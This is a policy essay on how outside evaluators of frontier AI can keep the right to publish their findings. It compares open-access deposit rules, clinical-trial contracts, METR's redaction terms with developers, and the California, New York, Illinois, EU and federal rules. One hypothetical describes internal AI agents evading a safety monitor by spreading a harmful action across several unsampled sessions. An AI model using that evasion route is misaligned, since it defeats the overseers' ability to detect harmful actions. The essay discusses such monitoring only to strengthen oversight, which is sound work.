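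Outside investigators revise their work too. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier versions of their report had gaps and open questions, so OpenAI agreed to further visits, and the work took six days. Charnock and colleagues think outside assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because developers change their internal systems so quickly. Reports on a fixed schedule would give a repository something definite to collect, although each could soon be out of date.

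Without a journal, there are also no referees to ask for missing methods or results. Amazon has promised to publish "information about" its safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this is not a promise to publish all the assessments, and gives Amazon a score of 25% for sharing its results. Amazon could keep its promise with a single paragraph. A rule that required developers to deposit "the evaluation" without defining it would have the same weakness.

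### Could a law require deposit on its own?

Someone who accepted all this could still defend the model by dropping rights retention. Deposit is a separate requirement, so a legislature could order developers to deposit their results without changing copyright law.

This has a precedent in open access. Harvard's policy combined deposit with copyright retention, and let authors opt out because some would object to retaining copyright. *Weaken the Harvard OA Mandate To Strengthen It* (Harnad, 2008) proposed requiring every author, without exception, to deposit the final refereed draft as soon as a journal accepted it, while only recommending copyright retention.

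Harnad (2008) explained in a mailing-list message that if a publisher insisted on an embargo, the repository would show everyone the paper's basic details immediately and open the full text later. An AI repository could also list the model, the test, the tester and the date while part of the report stayed closed. Outsiders could then distinguish a model that nobody had tested from one whose results the developer was withholding, which they cannot do from existing counts of published evaluations.

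The argument is sound for deposit. A law can bind a developer that doesn't want anyone's grant, and NIH's deposit rate rose most after Congress made deposit compulsory. As iRights.info's *Federal Constitutional Court* explains, the German judges decided only that the state had no power to impose this duty to publish, and left open whether such a duty violates academic freedom. The ruling therefore does not show that duties to publish are unlawful in general.

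But a law for developers would have to require more than Harnad's rule does. By the time a journal accepts a paper, the author has done the research, written it up and decided to publish. A developer that only had to deposit its results could test less, or stop before anyone wrote a report. An academic who avoids deposit by never publishing will probably damage their own career, while a developer that skips an optional test may save money and avoid bad publicity. The law would therefore have to specify which tests to run, what to report and where to deposit the report. Some statutes already require parts of this. The law could borrow the archive, the deadline and the public record from open access, but it would not need rights retention, because the developer already has the rights.

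Only mandatory deposit is useful for a developer's own tests, and a government or some other body with leverage has to impose it. Grant-funded academics and public institutes can use both deposit and rights retention with little change, though they may still need the developer to give them access. Rights retention is most useful to an outside evaluator under contract, which has results to publish that another party may try to block. The evaluator has to secure the right to publish before it accepts the developer's confidentiality terms.

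## Keeping an outside evaluator's right to publish

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating contracts with outside evaluators, and the people involved disagreed about who should decide what the public could read.

### What the two companies asked for

The negotiations concerned embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access like its staff's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to hosting such a team whether or not its rivals did. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

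Two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters said the companies were less generous in private. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies also wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to the summary of the account in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, though only one of the two people said so.

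Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

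Anthropic's exception for new firms is large. A newcomer may well make mistakes about an unfamiliar model, so an accuracy review is reasonable, but an evaluator can receive corrections without giving the developer the final decision. A company could also keep hiring new firms so that the exception always applies.

OpenAI's position leaves more decisions to the evaluator, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as secret. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a competitor might be interested in how a company monitors its own AI agents, and an evaluator needs the same details to judge whether the monitoring works.

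Terms seem to vary between evaluators. Stan describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that says developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Neither company described terms this permissive in its reply.

### What the evaluators asked for

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. For instance, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest.

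*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Amodei's offer on 12 September 2026. Six days later, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish their evidence along with their findings. A developer could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, public safety, personal privacy or customers' sensitive information. The signatories also want developers to limit the scope of confidentiality agreements, and evaluators to disclose the terms they worked under.

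The letter lists intellectual property among the permitted reasons, so it narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. A developer and an evaluator who both accepted the letter in full could still disagree about whether a particular number involved a "critical" interest.

Charnock and colleagues add a way to handle such disagreements. The evaluator sends the developer a draft, and the developer has a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator keeps control of the text, so the developer can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The published report states whether any redactions are material to its conclusions. These terms should be in the contract before the work begins. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, also signed the open letter, so the similarity between the two sets of terms is unsurprising.

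A statement of whether the redactions affect a report's conclusions reveals no secret, and it helps readers judge how far to rely on the published evidence. It is like the public entry for a closed paper in Harnad's repository, which describes the paper without releasing its text. It also gives the developer a reason to redact less, because a report marked "the main conclusion depends on redacted evidence" does little to reassure customers.

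### What evaluators have been able to publish

METR worked under several sets of terms in 2026. Between February and March, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies' redactions removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

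The companies still had considerable power over that report. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the project, they could review and redact claims before approving disclosure. A company could also leave at any point, and METR would then have treated it as never having taken part. A journal that rejects a paper can't normally make the author hide the study in this way. The option to withdraw this way probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an experiment, but readers can't rule out that a fifth company saw its private results and withdrew.

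For METR's investigation at OpenAI that summer, the two sides instead agreed in advance on a description that METR could publish, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond it. This guarantees the public a minimum of information whatever the investigators find, but it is less useful if they find something that neither side had thought to describe. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators also could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

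METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers Anthropic's August report. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, including an improvement to their methods, but changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, and they expected different terms in future.

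The reviewers read Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained examples missing from the public version. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. The missing examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the public version could therefore have reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason. This would matter once a model was more capable, because the main reason to think the risk was low would be gone and the weak monitoring would remain.

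Anthropic's new arrangement began in the same month. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could still require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

Readers could see the effect of that authority within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found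 most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

| METR's work in 2026 | Developer's power to stop publication | What the developer could remove | What happened |
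|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, covering February and March | Could withdraw, and METR would treat it as never having taken part | Claims that it reviewed before approval | METR noted any redaction that mattered |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto | Any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | No veto | Any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

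Anthropic gave up its veto between the October and November documents, yet it removed far more from the second, probably because the November team had deeper access. The October reviewers had worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, while the November team saw a great deal of other private material. More access usually means more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a developer's openness.

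Anthropic did not use its powers to remove every judgement that might hurt its reputation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

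If METR publishes its conclusions without the evidence, readers still have to rely on its judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report test scores, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on those tests. METR found that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Outside researchers might well have chosen a different one, but they can't properly challenge METR's interpretation when they have only a table describing the evidence.

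### How universities dealt with drug companies

University doctors who tested drugs for manufacturers faced this problem decades earlier. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, began comparing the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. The manufacturer paid for the study, and the contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found the drugs equivalent. The company objected, and in January 1995 she withdrew a paper that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had already accepted. The journal published it in April 1997.

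Many universities now refuse to give a company that kind of control. Under a typical clinical-trial agreement, the researchers send the sponsor a draft before submitting it, often 30 to 60 days ahead. The sponsor can comment, ask them to remove its confidential information and sometimes obtain a short delay to file a patent, but it cannot forbid publication. The university negotiates the contract, so researchers don't have to refuse a company that may pay for their next study.

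Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed research administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 41% would let it stop researchers from sharing data with third parties after the trial. Denying sponsors a veto protects the right to publish, but a sponsor that writes the first draft may have little need to block publication because it can already shape what the paper says.

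The survey recorded what administrators said they would accept, while *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm, You and colleagues, 2016) examined trial protocols, or study plans. It covered 647 protocols for industry-sponsored trials that research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication rights, and 393 of the 456 gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Because that figure combines the two rights, it doesn't show how many companies had a veto. Only 39 protocols described an agreement with no constraints on publication.

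The same team then checked the articles that came out of these trials. Of the 268 published trials whose protocols contained a publication agreement the team could read, 197 had articles that did not mention it. Readers of those articles could not tell what the company had been allowed to do. METR's redaction statements are better in this respect because they disclose the developer's powers even where the developer did not use them.

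Neither study counted how often a sponsor stopped or altered a paper, so the success rate of the university clauses is uncertain. Such cases would be hard to count because a researcher who expects an objection may soften the draft before the company sees it. An AI evaluator could do the same under a veto that is never used.

### A clause that comes before the developer's contract

Grant-funded evaluators could borrow from both the universities and Plan S. Suppose a foundation pays for an evaluator's work and writes this into the grant:

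> The evaluator will deposit its report in an approved public repository within 45 days of sending the developer a draft. The developer may ask the evaluator to remove specific passages that contain trade secrets, personal data or details useful to an attacker. If the two disagree, an independent reviewer named in their contract will decide. The evaluator will withhold a disputed passage until then, but will deposit the rest of the report on time. The evaluator will mark every removal, give the reason for it and state whether any conclusion depends on the removed text. The evaluator will show this clause to the developer before signing any contract, and will not accept terms that conflict with it.

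This is a prior obligation, so it binds only the evaluator. If the evaluator signed a conflicting confidentiality agreement, the developer could enforce that agreement and the foundation could demand its money back.

A prior licence would not help, because it does not cancel the evaluator's promise of confidentiality. The evaluator therefore has to use the clause during negotiations, when it can truthfully tell the developer that it would lose its funding if it accepted a veto over publication. The developer then writes the same terms into the access contract, where they bind both sides.

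Say the evaluator spends May testing a monitor that watches a developer's internal AI agents for harmful actions, and sends a draft on 1 June. In one paragraph, the evaluator reports that the monitor missed 34 of 120 planted harmful actions. In the same paragraph, it explains that the monitor reads only one in five code-editing sessions, and that agents usually escaped notice when they spread an action over several sessions.

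On 15 June the developer asks the evaluator to remove the whole paragraph as a trade secret. The clause requires the developer to specify the passages and give reasons. It says the one-in-five rate would reveal how much computing power it uses for monitoring and help an attacker avoid detection. The evaluator accepts this and cuts the rate. The developer also wants to remove the score, arguing that a competitor could use it to work out the quality of its system. The evaluator refuses, because its conclusion that the monitoring is inadequate is based on those 34 misses.

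The dispute goes to the reviewer, who still hasn't decided when the 45 days end on 16 July. The evaluator deposits the report that day with the score withheld and a note in its place: "Result withheld at the developer's request; under review; the conclusion on monitoring depends on it." On 30 July the reviewer decides that the number of misses is not a trade secret. The evaluator adds it to the repository copy but leaves out the sampling rate, with a note explaining why.

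Keeping a disputed passage closed favours the developer, and a funder might reasonably want the opposite. But the evaluator can still publish a withheld score later, whereas disclosing a secret can't be undone. Because the rest of the report has a fixed publication date, the developer gains less from prolonging a dispute. A developer could still dispute every paragraph, so the contract would also need to set a deadline for the reviewer.

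Under the terms METR accepted for the October review, Anthropic could have blocked the same paragraph by vetoing the entire document. Under the November terms, which METR also accepted, a developer could have removed both the rate and the score because they were non-public. METR could then have disclosed only that its finding on monitoring depended on redacted information. The clause would let the public see the score, as long as the reviewer was competent and independent of the developer. The hardest part may be finding a reviewer who knows enough about monitoring AI agents and has worked for neither side.

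The clause suits an organisation like METR better than a consulting firm. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. Other funders must therefore cover its running costs, and they could make the clause a condition of their funding. Accenture's evaluators work at Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for their work, so there is no other funder to impose the clause.

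### The developer can choose somebody else

A publisher that refuses every author with a Plan S grant loses many papers, but a developer that refuses one evaluator may lose very little, because it can invite a more accommodating one or do without. If a single foundation imposed a strict clause, its grantees might get less access than their competitors, and the public would get fewer good reports.

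Developers choose which outside evaluators get access to their models. In a September article, Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused to submit its latest model to a British institute but had promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had investigated the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic made both decisions itself, though it may have had good reasons for them.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre shared with some of them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier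 AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

The point about authority is correct, and no clause in an evaluator's grant would change it. But dropping a respected evaluator does have consequences for a developer. Anthropic announced METR's arrival publicly, partly to show that it could be held to account, and an abrupt departure would attract attention. A grant could add to that attention by requiring the evaluator to record publicly any developer that refused its terms or ended its access, the reverse of the silent exit in METR's four-company project. Some developers would no doubt decline to open talks on that basis.

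Evaluators keep complete editorial freedom when they test a publicly available model without the developer's help, as METR did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. But such tests can't replace embedded evaluation.

If most credible evaluators insisted on the same terms, a developer would find it harder to get an evaluator to accept weaker ones. cOAlition S relied on this effect when its members adopted a common policy, and the AEF-1 standard could serve a similar purpose. Its early users include METR, SecureBio, and the nonprofit Transluce, which used it for a mental-health evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has too many gaps to establish independence.

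For example, one item on its checklist is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month can answer no, as can someone waiting for a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that the answer on the checklist was still "No". He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

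AEF-1 also offers little protection against a competitor's influence. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

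These are real gaps, and adding a question about recent and prospective employment would easily fix one of them. His larger claim, that the evaluations are "clearly captured", goes further than the examples support. The checklist missed the job talks, but he learned of them from METR's own disclosures, so the wider practice of disclosure worked. An evaluator with a conflict of interest may still report honestly, though readers have less reason to assume so.

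Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason to please the developer now, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this. A right to publish doesn't help much either, because the evaluator may soften the report without being asked. A biologist, by contrast, rarely needs a journal's goodwill to run the next experiment.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would address this more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, fund them from an industry fee and assign them to audits. A developer would no longer pay its evaluator directly or decide whether to invite it back. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants a similar system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from picking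 the most lenient one.

A clearinghouse could also make the model clause much stronger by requiring every accredited auditor to accept the same publication terms, so that a developer could not get different terms by asking for another auditor. The clearinghouse would then play the role that the funder plays under Plan S, using money that came from developers but that no single developer controlled.

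The federation proposes this body partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan pressure. Under its proposal, private auditors would do the technical work and the government would oversee them. This gives individual tests some protection, but political appointees could still influence which auditors are accredited and which companies they audit.

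The proposed fee is also optional. Developers that already welcome scrutiny would be the most likely to join, while one with something to hide could decline to pay and keep choosing its own evaluators. That developer would join the clearinghouse only if a law, or a customer it needed to keep, required it to.

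## Laws and funding conditions that could bind developers

Large AI developers don't depend on research grants, so their closest equivalent to a funder is often a government that can fine them for releasing a model without disclosing its test results. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws of this kind. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements, though it could also attach conditions to the models it buys and the research it funds.

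### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to check the companies' claims.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets duties according to a developer's size. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report by the time they release the model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no safety results. Only a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and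 their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

Suppose a developer writes 40 pages on whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It could summarize them in one paragraph, reporting that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold without giving the method or scores. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to be honest, but it wouldn't have to include enough detail for anyone to check the conclusion.

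Many safety evaluations fall outside the law because they don't assess what it defines as catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. CAISI's agent-hijacking test would probably not qualify.

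Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of models it uses internally. The assessments stay confidential, and the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could base public disclosures on these summaries, with sensitive contents redacted. This would add relatively little work, since developers already have to write the summaries.

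A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, and the developer does not have to send anyone the full version, but the five-year rule preserves evidence that the attorney general could seek in a lawsuit.

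A bigger weakness of the redaction rule is that it applies only to information the developer removes from a document it publishes, and the law requires only summaries. A developer that leaves an unfavorable score out of the summary has arguably redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to justify the omission or retain the score.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum is 0.2% of its $500 million annual revenue.

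SB 53 overrides some contracts, much as Germany's secondary publication right does. A developer cannot use a contract to stop employees who assess or manage serious safety risks from reporting a substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. But the law does not protect disclosure to the public, and it does not cover outside evaluators, who still depend on the terms they negotiate.

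Large developers must also follow the safety framework they publish, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer that promised in its framework to deposit full evaluation reports could therefore face a fine for withholding one. It could drop the promise by changing the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

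New York softened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment narrowed the definition of a large developer by basing it on revenue instead of computing power. Lawmakers also dropped third-party audits and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

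New York's final act resembles California's. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report on their websites by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York adds a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers must help fund this oversight, whereas the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would depend on an optional fee.

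Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, includes the audit requirement that New York dropped. From January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. The act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

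The audit could catch a developer that falsely claims to have run a test, although the developer hires the auditor. The audit also checks only compliance with the law, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had published every required summary while the public still had only summaries.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted were presumably below the threshold, so the state laws would not have required safety results for them.

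The European Union demands more information, but mostly in private. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model by the time they put it on the European market. The report includes the evaluations and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable.

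The public gets only a summarised version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories make the first judgement about whether it is necessary, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show compliance with the act in another way.

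| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What the public gets | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Transparency report on similar lines | Transparency report on similar lines | Summary, where necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
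| When | By release | By release | From 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 | No fixed date for the summary |
| Who must receive the full text | Nobody; the developer keeps redacted material for five years | Follows California's model | Follows California's model, plus a compliance auditor from 2028 | The AI Office, by release |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

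Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois fines, which only the state's attorney general can seek. European fines can be much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company with €10 billion in annual turnover up to €300 million.

### The federal government's voluntary approach

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies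 instead of regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

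The roadmap is the only item on that list that the companies have to announce. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the listed commitments requires them to publish the auditors' findings. A company could meet every deadline even if its contract barred the auditor from publishing anything. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, so the accord does not cover them.

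The government's own testing is even less open. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a voluntary framework in which security agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how well models can hack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if a model crosses a classified threshold, the agencies ask the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

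The government has not published a definition of the models it covers or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to assess models too, because the centres have security clearance and no financial stake in the outcome. Their assessments could catch errors, but the results would still be secret.

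The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the Trump administration in September. The administration then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has an obvious reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, but it less obviously needs to hide who takes part and on what terms. The dispute also suggests that public records law may not make evaluation reports public once a federal agency has them. If Congress wanted the public to see the reports, it would have to say so in the statute.

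### How the rules compare with Plan S

Plan S requires the full text of a paper, without delay, in an open repository. None of these instruments meets all three requirements:

| Instrument | Full text for the public | No delay | Open repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No, mainly summaries | Yes, for released models | No, the developer's website |
| EU Code of Practice | No, the AI Office gets it | Only for the AI Office | No |
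| White House Accord | No announced duty to publish findings | No date for finishing audits | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, the benchmark is classified | No public results | No |

State laws do best on timing. California's rule is stricter than a deadline counted from the end of a study, because a developer cannot release the model first and publish the summary months later. Of the 31 Chinese results that SemiAnalysis found, 22 were not available by launch and would have been late under California's rule.

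California's timing rule also has a gap, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and in that time only the state receives a summary of the risks.

The missing repository matters because a company controls what stays on its own website. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Zhu had to get fourteen of the files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions. In nine cases, a developer had replaced a file with changed text at the same address or under the same version label.

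The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changes it reports. A repository that kept each version under a permanent identifier would solve this at little expense, without requiring developers to disclose more than they already do.

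### Early evidence on compliance

Zhu also measured how well developers explain their revisions. Across twelve pairs of successive versions, developers failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% when a vague mention of the type of commitment counted as identifying the change. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

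These percentages don't measure how often developers broke the law, because some of the revisions predate SB 53, and the law requires a justification for a change, not a list of every change. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because an AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. Publishing a marked-up copy of each revision would be a simple remedy for unclear disclosure. When Anthropic did this for one revision, the copy showed all five material changes, two of which would have been unclear from its other accounts.

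Vague frameworks are also hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. SB 53 fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, but a promise only to "consider" pausing development is hard to break. Developers therefore take on more legal risk when they make precise commitments than when they make vague ones.

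Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data, and their responses suggest how they may treat a duty to summarise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI published a short, high-level document, and that Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models. Safety summaries could easily be just as brief and general, although developers that already publish long system cards have less reason to shorten them.

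There seems to be no public count of how much developers have redacted under SB 53. Anthropic labelled its August 2026 risk report as redacted, and METR's review showed that the missing examples mattered. Researchers could start a count from the justifications the law requires for redactions, but they would miss anything a developer had left out of a summary.

California also does not check compliance systematically. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. NIH could compare its list of grants with the papers in its archive, but California has no equivalent list of the evaluations developers have run.

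### Proposals for a federal law

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes basing it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and slower progress across the industry.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes proposed rules under which companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, well before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and would share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal deployment.

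Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. This would address one of the main weaknesses of evaluators' contracts, which is that a developer can refuse all evaluators. The law would still need to specify what evaluators may publish. Under the principles as Stanton reports them, regulators and evaluators would get the sensitive details, but developers would not have to deposit full results for the public.

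Anthropic has separately proposed minimum transparency requirements under which companies would post their safety frameworks on public websites they maintain themselves. Versions could still disappear from those websites, although companies would have to keep copies for at least five years.

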